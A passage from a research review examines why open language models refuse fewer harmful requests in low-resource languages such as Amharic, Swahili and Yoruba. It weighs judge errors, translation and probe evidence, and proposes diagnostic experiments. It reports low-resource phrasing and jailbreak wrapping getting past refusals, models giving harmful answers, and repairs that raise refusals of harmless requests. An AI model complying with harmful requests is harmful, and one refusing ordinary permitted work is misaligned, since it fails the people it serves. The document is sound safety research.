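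The few-shot gate was much more selective. On average, refusals of harmless requests in low-resource languages rose from 9.8% to 12.7%, although Qwen's refusals in Sinhala rose from 11.6% to 25.6%. All of these requests were easy to recognize as harmless, so refusals could increase more for requests that are harder to recognize as harmless.

We know little about how often the trained and edited models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because Yang, Bu, Liang and their colleagues didn't report it. They tested general abilities such as knowledge or mathematics, which would expose a model that refused everything. But as the dose calculation for Language B showed, a model that recognizes harm poorly can still refuse nearly all harmful requests if it also refuses most harmless ones.

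In one of Bu and colleagues' examples, Qwen answered a Swahili question about which country to bomb by naming Kenya. After the repair, it replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it. The researchers present this reply as safe, but it gives no sign that the model recognised the harm.

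## Which measurement problems could imitate either explanation?

Measurement errors can make a calibration failure look like a representation failure, or the reverse. One source of error is the judge, the model that decides which replies count as refusals. Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models on the same machine-translated requests. Wang and colleagues translated each reply into English and had WildGuard classify the translation. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the reply in its original language.

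| Harmful requests refused (%), WildGuard / GPT-4o-mini | English | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.4 / 89.5 | 76.6 / 77.3 | 26.0 / 43.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.6 / 97.9 | 92.1 / 88.3 | 43.4 / 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1 / 92.7 | 70.8 / 50.5 | 17.1 / 20.8 |

The results are close in English, but in Yoruba GPT-4o-mini counted far more refusals by Qwen and Gemma than WildGuard did. In Korean, Llama's measured refusal rate was 20 points higher with WildGuard. Each group generated its own replies, so different settings may explain part of these gaps.

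Aziz and colleagues also had people label 600 replies, 100 from each low-resource language. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 92.5% of the replies overall and on 91% of those in Yoruba. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.787 overall. This agreement suggests that WildGuard missed some real refusals in Yoruba. But the annotators also saw machine translations of the replies, so translation errors could have misled them too.

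If a judge misses real refusals, the model appears to refuse less often than it does. When a probe can still detect harm in the same language, the missed refusals look like a calibration or routing failure. This may have happened outside the lowest-resource tier. Aziz and colleagues also tried PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, and with it Llama's measured refusal rate in Korean was 95.6% instead of 50.5%. Across the four medium-resource languages that PolyGuard covers, Llama's shortfall compared with high-resource languages shrank from 16 points to 5, and Qwen's shrank from 9 to 6. The human labels don't cover these languages, so we don't know which judge is more accurate, but the evidence for miscalibrated refusal in medium-resource languages is weaker than it looked.

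The opposite error makes recognition of harm look worse than it is. GPT-4o-mini missed 13 real refusals but wrongly counted 32 other replies as refusals, which is 6.8% of the replies that people did not consider refusals. At that rate, a model that never refused a harmless request would still appear to refuse about 7% of them, and the reported average for low-resource languages is 9.8%. The error rate can't be the same everywhere, because Gemma and Llama's reported refusal rate for harmless requests in Swahili is about 1%. Still, judging errors could account for many of the refusals of harmless requests that seemed to be evidence against a pure calibration failure.

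The choice of judge can also change how well a model seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Qwen's measured refusal rates in Burmese are 29.5% for harmful requests and 8.4% for harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity *d′* of about 0.8. With Qwen3Guard, a guard model, the rates are 31.8% and 26.8%, and *d′* falls to about 0.1. People checked only GPT-4o-mini's labels, and agreement was lowest in Burmese, at 88%.

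Translating replies before judging them seems to work better in some languages than in others. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared judgments of original and translated replies and found close agreement in well-resourced languages, but possible loss of information in Zulu. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and its instructions in every language. This is not yet standard practice. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared their judge's verdicts with human judgments.

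A few results don't depend on a judge. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, a program recorded whether the model made a tool call, so the drop in selectivity from 35.5 points in English to 1.4 in Igbo can't be a judging error.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Many replies in low-resource languages are neither refusals nor usable answers. Native speakers in Oppong and colleagues' study found repetition in every model's output. Qwen2.5 replied to Twi requests in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and its Amharic script was badly corrupted. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, copied Twi prompts back or inserted Bible verses. These observations are qualitative, so we don't know how common each problem was.

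Ifebi and colleagues, by contrast, rated nearly all replies coherent. Their automatic check required a reply of at least 20 characters, mostly valid characters, and a detected language that was English or the language of the request. A reply that repeats the question five times in correct Swahili would pass, so the check can't show that a model understood the request or answered it. They still take the high coherence rate as confirmation that the differences between languages are real safety failures, and they counted every coherent reply as a successful attack unless WildGuard classified it as a refusal. The two studies share only one low-resource language, Swahili, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

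Suppose a model understands 40% of requests in some language. It refuses 90% of the harmful requests it understands and 1% of the harmless ones, and responds to everything else with rambling text. If the judge counts rambling as a non-refusal, the measured refusal rates are 36% for harmful requests and 0.4% for harmless ones. That looks like a calibration failure, since the model refuses fewer harmful requests and still rarely refuses harmless ones. But a lower refusal threshold wouldn't help with the 60% of requests that the model doesn't understand.

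The same rates would result if the model understood every request but garbled 60% of its replies. If the judge then mistook a quarter of the garbled replies for refusals, both rates would rise by 15 points, to 51% and 15.4%. The model would seem to recognise harm poorly, although the only fault was in its writing.

Studies that count harmful answers instead of refusals have the opposite problem, because a broken reply then looks safe. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 64.3% of the English requests that led to a tool call, and to 52.7% of those in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25%, while the estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Among the requests the models understood, excluding those about copyright, the harmful share was no lower in the other languages (71.0%) than in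 English (67.9%). The apparent gain in safety seems to come mostly from a loss of comprehension, although an automated audit, not people, sorted the unusable answers from the refusals.

### Harm lost or gained in translation

If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation, a model can rightly answer it, but the study will record a missed refusal. The model's activations will also resemble those for harmless requests. If a harmless request becomes harmful in translation, the study will count a justified refusal as a mistake. Both errors make the two kinds of request harder to tell apart, so they falsely suggest weak recognition of harm.

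However, translation errors can't explain the largest failures. Qwen refuses 4.4% of the harmful Amharic requests in Aziz and colleagues' test, while Gemma refuses 72.7% of the same translations, so most of them must still be recognisably harmful.

In a second check, *Disentangling Language Effects* found that, across ten models, harmful requests in Igbo led to tool calls 27.5 percentage points more often than the same requests in English. When the researchers kept only translations that other models judged faithful in meaning and harmful intent, the difference was still 23.3 points. They couldn't find suitable native speakers to validate the requests, so some translation errors may remain.

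Similarity scores are a weaker check. Wang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Yoruba and back into English, and scored the results 72 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Aziz and colleagues, who kept the languages of the original dataset, report 92 for Yoruba. The two studies should have used mostly the same text, so a difference this large probably comes from the scoring method.

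Even an accurate translation tests only harms that someone first described in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. One of those studies describes a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls translated benchmarks a necessary but insufficient first step. It translated two English test sets into five Indian languages and found that attacks succeeded much more often, especially when the requests had an adversarial structure.

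Locally written requests can produce very different refusal rates from translated ones. On IndoSafety, which combines translated and edited requests with ones that native speakers wrote, Gemma refused 14.9% of harmful requests without steering, Llama 16.2% and Qwen 6.0%. Gemma refuses 86.2% of the translated requests in Swahili, and Indonesian is unlikely to be harder for it than Swahili, so the content of the requests is a more likely reason for the gap. Besides blatant crimes, IndoSafety covers misleading information, excessive reliance on chatbots and local political sensitivities, and a model might answer many such requests in English too. Anyone who compared these rates with English refusal rates on AdvBench would wrongly blame the language for differences in the type of harm.

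Aziz and colleagues' steering results on the region-specific part of IndoSafety are more informative. Their classifier missed 3.3% of these requests in Qwen, compared with 5.9% for the whole benchmark. Yet Qwen did not refuse 39.4% of them even after the classifier had flagged them and the method had steered the model, compared with 27.9% for the whole benchmark. Llama shows the same pattern. For these models, a test without region-specific requests would underestimate how often steering fails after the classifier flags a request.

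Oppong and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of wording, because they paired each literal translation with a localised version of the same request. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase rose from 1.83% to 2.23% in Llama and fell from 1.00% to 0.87% in Mistral. Unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason these models fail to refuse, though the probabilities are so low that they had little room to fall.

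### Reading harm at the last token

Most of the probes described so far read activations at the end of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested whether such probes miss evidence of harm at earlier tokens. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak text such as role play. The probes caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests, but only 72.2% of the wrapped ones in Llama 3.1, 86.9% in Mistral and 63.6% in OLMo 3.

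Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the wrapped prompts that the probes had missed. In all 279, the same probe detected harm at the request's tokens but not at the last token. However, taking the highest score at any token also flagged every safe question in XSTest, so a high score somewhere in a prompt is not good evidence of harm.

A second analysis is more convincing. Doda fitted a statistical model to how activations change from token to token, again using only ordinary requests. The model detected 89.8% to 94.5% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. It also wrongly flagged only 6.0% to 15.0% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 23.0% to 36.0% for the probes. The sequence of activations therefore contained usable information that the last-token probes had missed.

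If the same thing happens in Amharic, a model could represent harm at the crucial word but carry little of that signal to the end of the prompt. A last-token probe would then have an AUROC near 0.5, and the representation would look degraded even though it was intact and the fault lay in routing the signal. Balani and Panda suggest that splitting words into many tokens may weaken the signal in this way. Doda studied jailbreaks, not low-resource languages, so the result shows only that such a loss is possible.

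Searching many tokens and layers for the best result creates the opposite bias. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.027. The best of 100 independent useless probes would reach about 0.57 by luck. That is slightly above the 0.561 that Balani and Panda measured for Qwen in Amharic with hard negatives. They chose the layer for that measurement using English data alone.

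### What counts as low-resource?

The studies define resource tiers differently. Aziz and colleagues class Hindi as medium-resource, as do Balani and Panda. *Disentangling Language Effects* instead sorts languages by how much text they have in mC4, a collection built from Common Crawl, and classes Hindi as higher-resource. Ifebi and colleagues put Hindi in the same tier as Swahili, which the other three studies class as low-resource.

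Averaging over a tier of dissimilar languages can make weak recognition of harm look like a calibration failure. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.99 and a refusal rate of 90% in one language, and an AUROC of 0.75 and a refusal rate of 10% in another. The averages are 0.87 and 50%, which suggest that the model recognises harm fairly well but often fails to act on it. In fact, it has almost no problem in the first language and separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in the second. Ifebi and colleagues' third tier has this kind of mix. By their silhouette scores, the models separate the two kinds of request much less well in Swahili than in Turkish, Indonesian or Hindi, so results for single languages are more reliable than tier averages.

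### Do the findings apply to larger models?

Nearly all the studies comparing activations across languages used open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, models of this size understood far fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages than larger open models and closed models did. Representation failures may therefore be less common in larger models than the activation studies suggest.

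Kompella and Mahajan studied a larger model, Sarvam-30B, and found that its harmfulness direction was nearly the same in English and five Indian languages. Its size is only loosely comparable with that of the smaller models, because it uses just six of the 128 experts in a layer for each token. It also differs from them in ways that favour recognition of harm. Its developers built it for these languages, and it writes its reasoning almost entirely in English script, even when it responds in an Indian language. A probe identified the language of a request from the model's activations 99.6% of the time in an early layer but only 40% of the time in the middle of the network, where guessing would give 17%. The model may therefore convert much of the request into a form shared across languages before deciding whether to refuse, which a small model might be unable to do in Amharic.

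Kompella and Mahajan also examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that they ran without written reasoning. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English. As in Sarvam-30B, one late component pushed towards refusal and another pushed against it. But strengthening the first raised refusals by at most 24 points before the output became incoherent. So the gap also appears in a second model of this size, but Kompella and Mahajan didn't test either model in an African language.

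For closed models, researchers can measure only behaviour. *Disentangling Language Effects* tested four closed models from 2025, which on average made the requested tool call for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the four, the figures were 21.3% and 77.4%. On average, the four made about 95% of the benign calls in both languages. If we again count missing calls as refusals, *d′* falls from about 2 in English to about 1 in Igbo, so a high threshold can't be the whole explanation even in these more capable models. The rate of harmful calls hardly changed for the open model Gemma 4 31B (34.1% in English and 36.3% in Igbo), so languages like Igbo don't always produce a large gap.

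## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers have mostly measured refusals, probes and steering in separate studies, with different requests, languages and layers. Six tests on the same model and requests could tell the explanations apart. The table shows the result each explanation predicts for each test, assuming the fault it describes is the only one.

| Test | Calibration failure | Representation failure | Routing failure |
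|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity *d′* of refusals | As high as in English | Lower | Lower, unless the signal arrives weak but clean |
| Probes with hard negatives | Transfer and in-language probes succeed | Both fail | In-language probe succeeds |
| New threshold set with hard negatives | Accuracy returns to the English level | Many harmless requests flagged | Depends on whether the chosen direction carries the information |
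| Adding the direction to matched requests | Harmful requests cross the threshold first | Harmful and harmless requests cross together | They cross together if no harm signal arrives |
| Copying activations from English | Copying the harm signal restores refusal | Copying the harm signal restores refusal | Copying the harm signal may fail where copying the later refusal signal works |
| More pre-training in the language | Little change | Refusals return | Little change, unless the language also becomes more like English inside the model |

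### Sensitivity from refusal rates alone

The cheapest test needs only the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. If scores are normally distributed with spread σ and the model refuses above a threshold τ, then *z*(*H*) = (μ₁ − τ)/σ and *z*(*F*) = (μ₀ − τ)/σ. Subtracting one from the other gives

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

The threshold cancels out, so moving it can't change *d′*. The next table extends the earlier estimates based on refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues, who don't report *d′* themselves.

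| Harmful / harmless refusal rate (%), and *d′* | English | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9 / 2.0, *d′* = 4.1 | 86.2 / 1.0, *d′* = 3.4 | 72.7 / 14.4, *d′* = 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7 / 0.4, *d′* = 4.1 | 38.6 / 0.8, *d′* = 2.1 | 9.8 / 7.0, *d′* = 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 / 0.4, *d′* = 3.9 | 22.9 / 9.0, *d′* = 0.6 | 4.4 / 5.4, *d′* = −0.1 |

The calculation assumes equal spreads and correct refusal labels, and some of the values depend on very few replies. Llama refused four of the 500 harmless Swahili requests. If it had refused none, the usual correction for a zero count (adding half a refusal) would give a *d′* of 2.8, still well below its English value of 4.1. To keep its English *d′* while refusing 38.6% of harmful requests, Llama would have to refuse about one harmless request in 180,000, and 500 requests are too few to measure a rate that low. Llama's drop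 in Swahili is therefore weak evidence against a threshold shift. Gemma's Swahili results are close to what a threshold shift predicts, since it refused five of the 500 harmless requests and the predicted number is about one.

A second check needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Raising the refusal threshold cannot make a model refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless. Aziz and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and low-resource language, and in all 18 the model refused fewer harmful requests than in English. Refusals of harmless requests also fell in one combination, Gemma in Swahili, but rose in the other 17, though for Llama in Swahili they rose only from two replies to four.

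Qwen in Amharic is the extreme case. Its *d′* is between about −0.35 and 0.16 when only sampling error is counted, far below 3.9. At face value, this rules out a pure threshold shift, but not a routing failure like the one in Language D, where *d′* is zero even though the harmfulness scores separate harmful from harmless requests well.

The threshold account could still be right if the judge mislabeled Qwen's Amharic replies. Qwen's rates in Amharic amount to refusals of 25 harmful and 27 harmless requests. The judge's error rate is nearly 7%, so all 52 could be labeling mistakes. Qwen would then refuse nothing in Amharic, which would be consistent with a very high threshold. Someone who reads Amharic could check this by reading the 52 replies.

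### Probes and refusals on the same requests

The second test combines measurements that earlier studies made separately. Researchers would take harmful requests and harmless ones worded like them, have native speakers check the translations, and record the model's replies and activations. They would record activations at the last token of the request as well as the last token of the prompt, since a probe at the end of the prompt may detect a coming refusal rather than recognition of harm. For each language, they would train four probes: a transfer probe and an in-language probe, each with easy and with hard negatives.

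The harmful requests that the model answered are the most informative. If the in-language probe ranks them above their harmless counterparts as reliably as it ranks the refused ones, information about harm was present even where refusal failed. The probe's overall AUROC can't establish this, because it can be above chance even when the probe detects no harm in the answered requests. For example, if a model refuses 30% of harmful requests, and the probe ranks those perfectly but the rest at chance, its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

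Each existing study includes part of this design. Aziz and colleagues recorded refusals but used transfer probes with easy negatives. Balani and Panda used transfer probes with both kinds of negatives but recorded no refusals. Ifebi and colleagues trained in-language probes on matched pairs and measured compliance, but they compared probe results with compliance by language, not request by request.

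Balani and Panda already collected activations for all 450 hard-test requests in ten languages, so they would only have to refit their probes to add in-language ones. If the new probes did poorly, a shortage of training data would be an unlikely explanation, since an English probe trained on the same number of requests reached 0.997 in cross-validation. They should also keep matched requests in the same fold and add a text-only classifier, two controls that Ifebi and colleagues don't report.

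Probes don't show whether the model understood the request. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested understanding without letting the model reply, so a refusal couldn't be mistaken for understanding or the reverse. The model saw a harmful request rewritten in a different script or spelling, along with four closely worded candidate meanings, and Bin Safi measured the probability it gave to each answer letter. Models refused 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8.1% of the others, so understanding made refusal more likely but was far from sufficient.

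Those requests weren't in low-resource languages, but the same test would work in Amharic. It would separate a failure to understand the words from a failure to connect them with danger. It needs a control for the question format, because in 6 of 18 combinations of model and script, the model couldn't reliably pick the right answer even when one option was a word-for-word copy of the request.

### A threshold set with hard negatives

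Aziz and colleagues showed that a few examples in the target language improve a classifier's threshold, but their harmless examples were everyday instructions. They also tried other collections of harmful requests, including one that native speakers translated. Because those collections contain no matched harmless requests, the researchers paired them with the same everyday instructions.

The third test repeats the procedure with hard negatives, both to set the threshold and to measure the result. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, Balani and Panda's AUROCs for Qwen imply that a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the hard negatives would catch the following shares of harmful requests.

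| Language | AUROC, hard negatives | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.997 | 99% |
| French | 0.993 | 97% |
| Arabic | 0.961 | 80% |
| Hindi | 0.931 | 67% |
| Telugu | 0.791 | 31% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 30% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 8% |

If the real results matched this forecast, resetting the threshold would be a reasonable fix for Arabic but a poor one for Swahili. The forecast depends on a probe trained in English, so a direction learned in Swahili might work better for that language.

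The gate's errors in Aziz and colleagues' experiments suggest that hard negatives, meaning harmless requests worded like harmful ones, would matter. In all three models, the harmless requests that the gate caused the model to refuse were closer to the classifier's threshold than those the model still answered. In Gemma, the average distance was 0.35 for the refused requests and 1.12 for the answered ones. Hard negatives would probably fall close to the threshold more often.

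The test would also need more examples than the 32 of each kind in the earlier experiment. Only one or two of 32 harmless requests would fall in the top 5%, too few to locate the threshold. A few hundred would be enough for a rough estimate.

Nobody seems to have published this test for low-resource languages. Like the few-shot gate, it would leave the model's own refusal threshold untested.

### Adding the direction to matched requests

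Researchers can test the model's own threshold by adding a direction to the activations at increasing doses and counting how many harmful requests and how many of their harmless counterparts the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues did this at 13 doses, but only for harmful requests.

The best way to read the results is to plot the refusal rate on harmful requests against the rate on harmless ones, with one point for each dose. Languages A and C would follow the English curve, and Language B would fall well below it. Unlike the earlier dose curves, this plot doesn't depend on the size of the doses. If a direction had half as much effect in Amharic, it would need doses twice as large, but the points would fall on the same curve.

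If refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together, the problem could be in either the representation or the routing, because in both cases the model's own harm signal adds nothing to the dose. The in-language probe can then distinguish these two explanations.

Balani and Panda propose a similar experiment: adding an English harmfulness direction to see whether it restores separation on hard negatives. Recovery would suggest a weak signal, while no recovery would suggest a deeper fault in the representation. But adding the same vector to every activation shifts all of a linear probe's scores at that layer by the same amount, so the probe's AUROC can't change. Any recovery would have to appear in later layers or in the replies, and it would have to be selective.

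Ivanova found that directions taken from languages in which the model seldom refuses have little effect, so the direction should come from English or a pool of high-resource languages. Experimenters should also test a random direction of the same size as a control, and count garbled replies as a separate category.

Kompella and Mahajan's steering result for Sarvam-30B gives one point on such a curve, but no one has measured a point for Qwen or Llama in Amharic.

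### Copying activations from the English request

In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one run of the model and insert it into another. Here they would run the English version of a request, save the activation at one layer, and insert it at the same layer while the model processes the Amharic version. Repeating this for every layer would show where an English activation is enough to make the model refuse the Amharic request.

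*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes a way to score each patch. Let *L* be the difference between the model's raw scores for the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token. Applied to this case, the effect of a patch at layer *l* is

*E*(*l*) = (*L*(patched) − *L*(Amharic)) / (*L*(English) − *L*(Amharic))

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the English preference for refusing. This score avoids some of the problems with judging garbled replies.

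The two versions of a request have different numbers of tokens, so most positions don't correspond. The tokens that the chat template adds after the request are the same in both runs, so they are the natural place to patch. But late in the network, the activation at the last of these tokens already contains the English refusal, so copying it would restore refusal whichever explanation is right.

Bin Safi ran the nearest published version of this test, copying the last token's activation from a request in its usual script to the rewritten request. As controls, Bin Safi also copied activations from an unrelated harmful request and from a harmless one. Bin Safi decided in advance to conclude that something specific to the request was missing if the matched request restored at least 25 points more refusal than the unrelated harmful one, and that nothing specific was missing if the difference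 was under 10. At the layer where the matched patch worked best, the difference was under 10 points in 27 of 30 combinations of model and script, meaning that the unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as the matched one. The result was unclear in the other three.

The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when given the signal. But the result doesn't show why the signal was missing, and Bin Safi concludes that patching a single position can't locate the fault.

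Copying only one component of the activation would be more informative. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which studies refusals by AI agents in English, takes a harmful prompt that gives the model access to tools and overwrites only its projection on the refusal direction, using the value from a matched prompt without tools. For languages, the same step would be

*h* → *h* + [(*h*ₑ − *h*) · *r*] *r*

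where *h* is the activation in the low-resource run, *h*ₑ the one from the English run and *r* the chosen direction, scaled to length one. Researchers could first copy the harmfulness component at the end of the request, then the refusal component at the end of the prompt. If the refusal component restores refusal and the harmfulness component doesn't, the fault lies between them, in routing. If the harmfulness component is enough, the later steps work, and the low-resource run must have produced a harm signal that was too weak, missing or along another direction.

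This test could also show whether the scores are lower or the threshold is higher in Amharic, which refusal rates can't show. If the scores are lower, copying in the English value of the refusal component should restore refusal. If the threshold is higher, restoring refusal will take a value larger than the English one.

Oppong and colleagues call for activation patching to confirm the gap they found in four African languages. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on refusal in low-resource languages.

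A rougher version works on closed models. Bin Safi asked models to convert a rewritten request back to its usual script and then answer their own conversion. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script, and the increase tended to be larger where the conversion was more accurate. With a low-resource language, the model would translate the request into English and then answer its own translation. If it refuses, it understood the original well enough to translate it and can refuse the request in English. Its failure to refuse in the original language must then arise after comprehension, though the test doesn't show at which step.

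### Teaching the language without teaching refusal

If a model answers harmful requests in Amharic because it represents Amharic badly, improving its Amharic should make it refuse more of them, even without safety training. Researchers could test this by continuing a chat model's pre-training on ordinary Amharic text, filtered to remove refusals, safety warnings and chatbot conversations. At intervals, they would measure the model's comprehension of Amharic, the in-language AUROC with hard negatives, and *d′*.

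If refusals recover as comprehension and probe accuracy improve, weak representation was probably what limited them. If both improve but refusals don't, the fault is more likely in calibration or routing. A recovery wouldn't completely rule out a routing failure, because better training in Amharic might also move the Amharic harm signal towards the direction the model uses for English.

The main complication is that later training can reverse a model's safety alignment, as noted in *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new languages. Oppong and colleagues found that the African-language model AfriqueQwen gave unsafe answers even in English, more noticeably than the other models they tested. A low refusal rate in an adapted model could therefore reflect lost safety training rather than a fault in how the model handles the language.

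A second copy of the model, trained on the same amount of English text, would show how much such training reduces refusal. *BYOL* also reports that model merging, which combines the parameters of different models, helps preserve behaviour learned in English. If researchers merge the Amharic model with the original, they should do the same with the English copy, since merging might restore refusals without improving the model's Amharic.

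*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which comes close to this design, reports that adding text in less-resourced languages made it easier to transfer safety behaviour from high-resource languages. That fits the representation account, but the method also includes safety training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the added text.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tests the other approach, safety training, on Qwen2.5-7B in Hausa. This model was chosen partly because it is generally capable, so its failures should reflect poor safety alignment rather than weak language modelling. Further pre-training on plain Hausa text would test that assumption. The study evaluates the model on 500 harmful Hausa requests and 200 benign ones from a general instruction dataset. Comparing safety training with further pre-training would also require hard negatives, which are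 benign requests that look harmful.

### Reader, representation and conditioning problems

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, give a mathematical way to decide whether a safety score that changes under translation can be repaired. They use the term "fiber" for a set of requests with the same meaning, such as an English request and its checked translations. People group the requests before anyone looks inside the model.

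The model's safety score is *h* · *u* − τ, and it refuses when the score is positive. The vector *u* is the "reader". Let *w* be the direction in which harm moves the activation, and let the columns of a matrix *B* be the directions in which a change of language moves it. Two quantities describe the problem:

ρ = ‖*B*ᵀ*u*‖

χ = the smallest ‖*B*ᵀ*r*‖ over all readers *r* with *r* · *w* = 1

The current exposure ρ measures how strongly the current reader responds to language. The intrinsic exposure χ is the weakest response to language that any reader could have while keeping its full response to harm.

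A two-dimensional example is enough to show the three possible diagnoses. Suppose harm moves the activation along (1, 0), the current readout direction is also (1, 0), and language moves the activation along a single direction.

| Language direction | ρ | χ | Reader that ignores language | Length of that reader | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | Reader problem |
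| (0.995, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0 | (1, −9.95) | 10 | Conditioning problem |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | None | – | Representation problem |

If the problem is the reader, a better reader removes the effect of language. If the problem is conditioning, such a reader exists, but its vector is so long that it magnifies noise, here up to tenfold. If the problem is the representation, language and harm move the activation in the same direction, so no linear reader can measure harm without also measuring language.

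Ahnouch and Elaachak tested the diagnosis on artificial data. They built three cases with identical scores under the present reader, so that behaviour alone couldn't distinguish them. New readers reduced the effect of language by 71% in the case with a reader problem, by 13% in the case with a conditioning problem and not at all in the case with a representation problem.

They also ran part of the analysis on a real multilingual sentence encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors, using 300 professionally translated sentences. Because of a conditioning problem, the reader that exactly cancelled the language differences in the training data made the scores less stable on new sentences. A more conservative reader reduced the effect of language by 7% in the languages used to fit it and by 13% in other languages. The experiment shows that the diagnosis can be computed on real activations,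 but it doesn't show what the diagnosis would find in Qwen, because the sentences were harmless and the encoder doesn't refuse anything.

The three diagnoses don't match the three explanations of missed refusals. In Language C, scores drop uniformly, which means that the language shifts activations along the harm direction. Ahnouch and Elaachak's method would classify this as a representation problem, because it looks for one reader and one threshold for all languages. But it is a calibration failure, which a separate threshold for Language C would fix.

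A routing failure can count as a reader problem. In Language D, the model does not use the component that carries the harm signal. A new reader, (1, 2), would give harmful requests an average score of 8 and harmless requests 0, both in Language D and in high-resource languages. The method, used with an in-language probe, could therefore show whether one new reader would work for every language or whether each language needs its own threshold.

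### A decision procedure

The procedure applies to one model in one language at a time.

1. Ask native speakers to check the translations and label the refusals, and include harmless requests worded like the harmful ones.
2. Compute *d′* in English and in the other language. If *d′* is about the same and harmless refusals haven't risen, treat the gap as a calibration failure and adjust the threshold.
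3. If *d′* has fallen, train in-language probes at several layers and at both token positions. If none separates the requests better than a text-only classifier, a representation failure is the likeliest explanation. The multiple-choice test can then show whether the model understands the requests at all.
4. If a probe does succeed, add the direction at increasing doses. If harmful requests cross the threshold well before harmless ones, the signal reaches refusal but is too weak, and steering or a lower threshold should help. If they cross together, suspect a routing failure and copy components from the English run to find where the signal stops.
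5. After any repair, measure both refusal rates again on new requests. If harmless refusals have risen about as much as harmful ones, the repair has made the model more cautious without making it better at telling the requests apart, so return to step 3.
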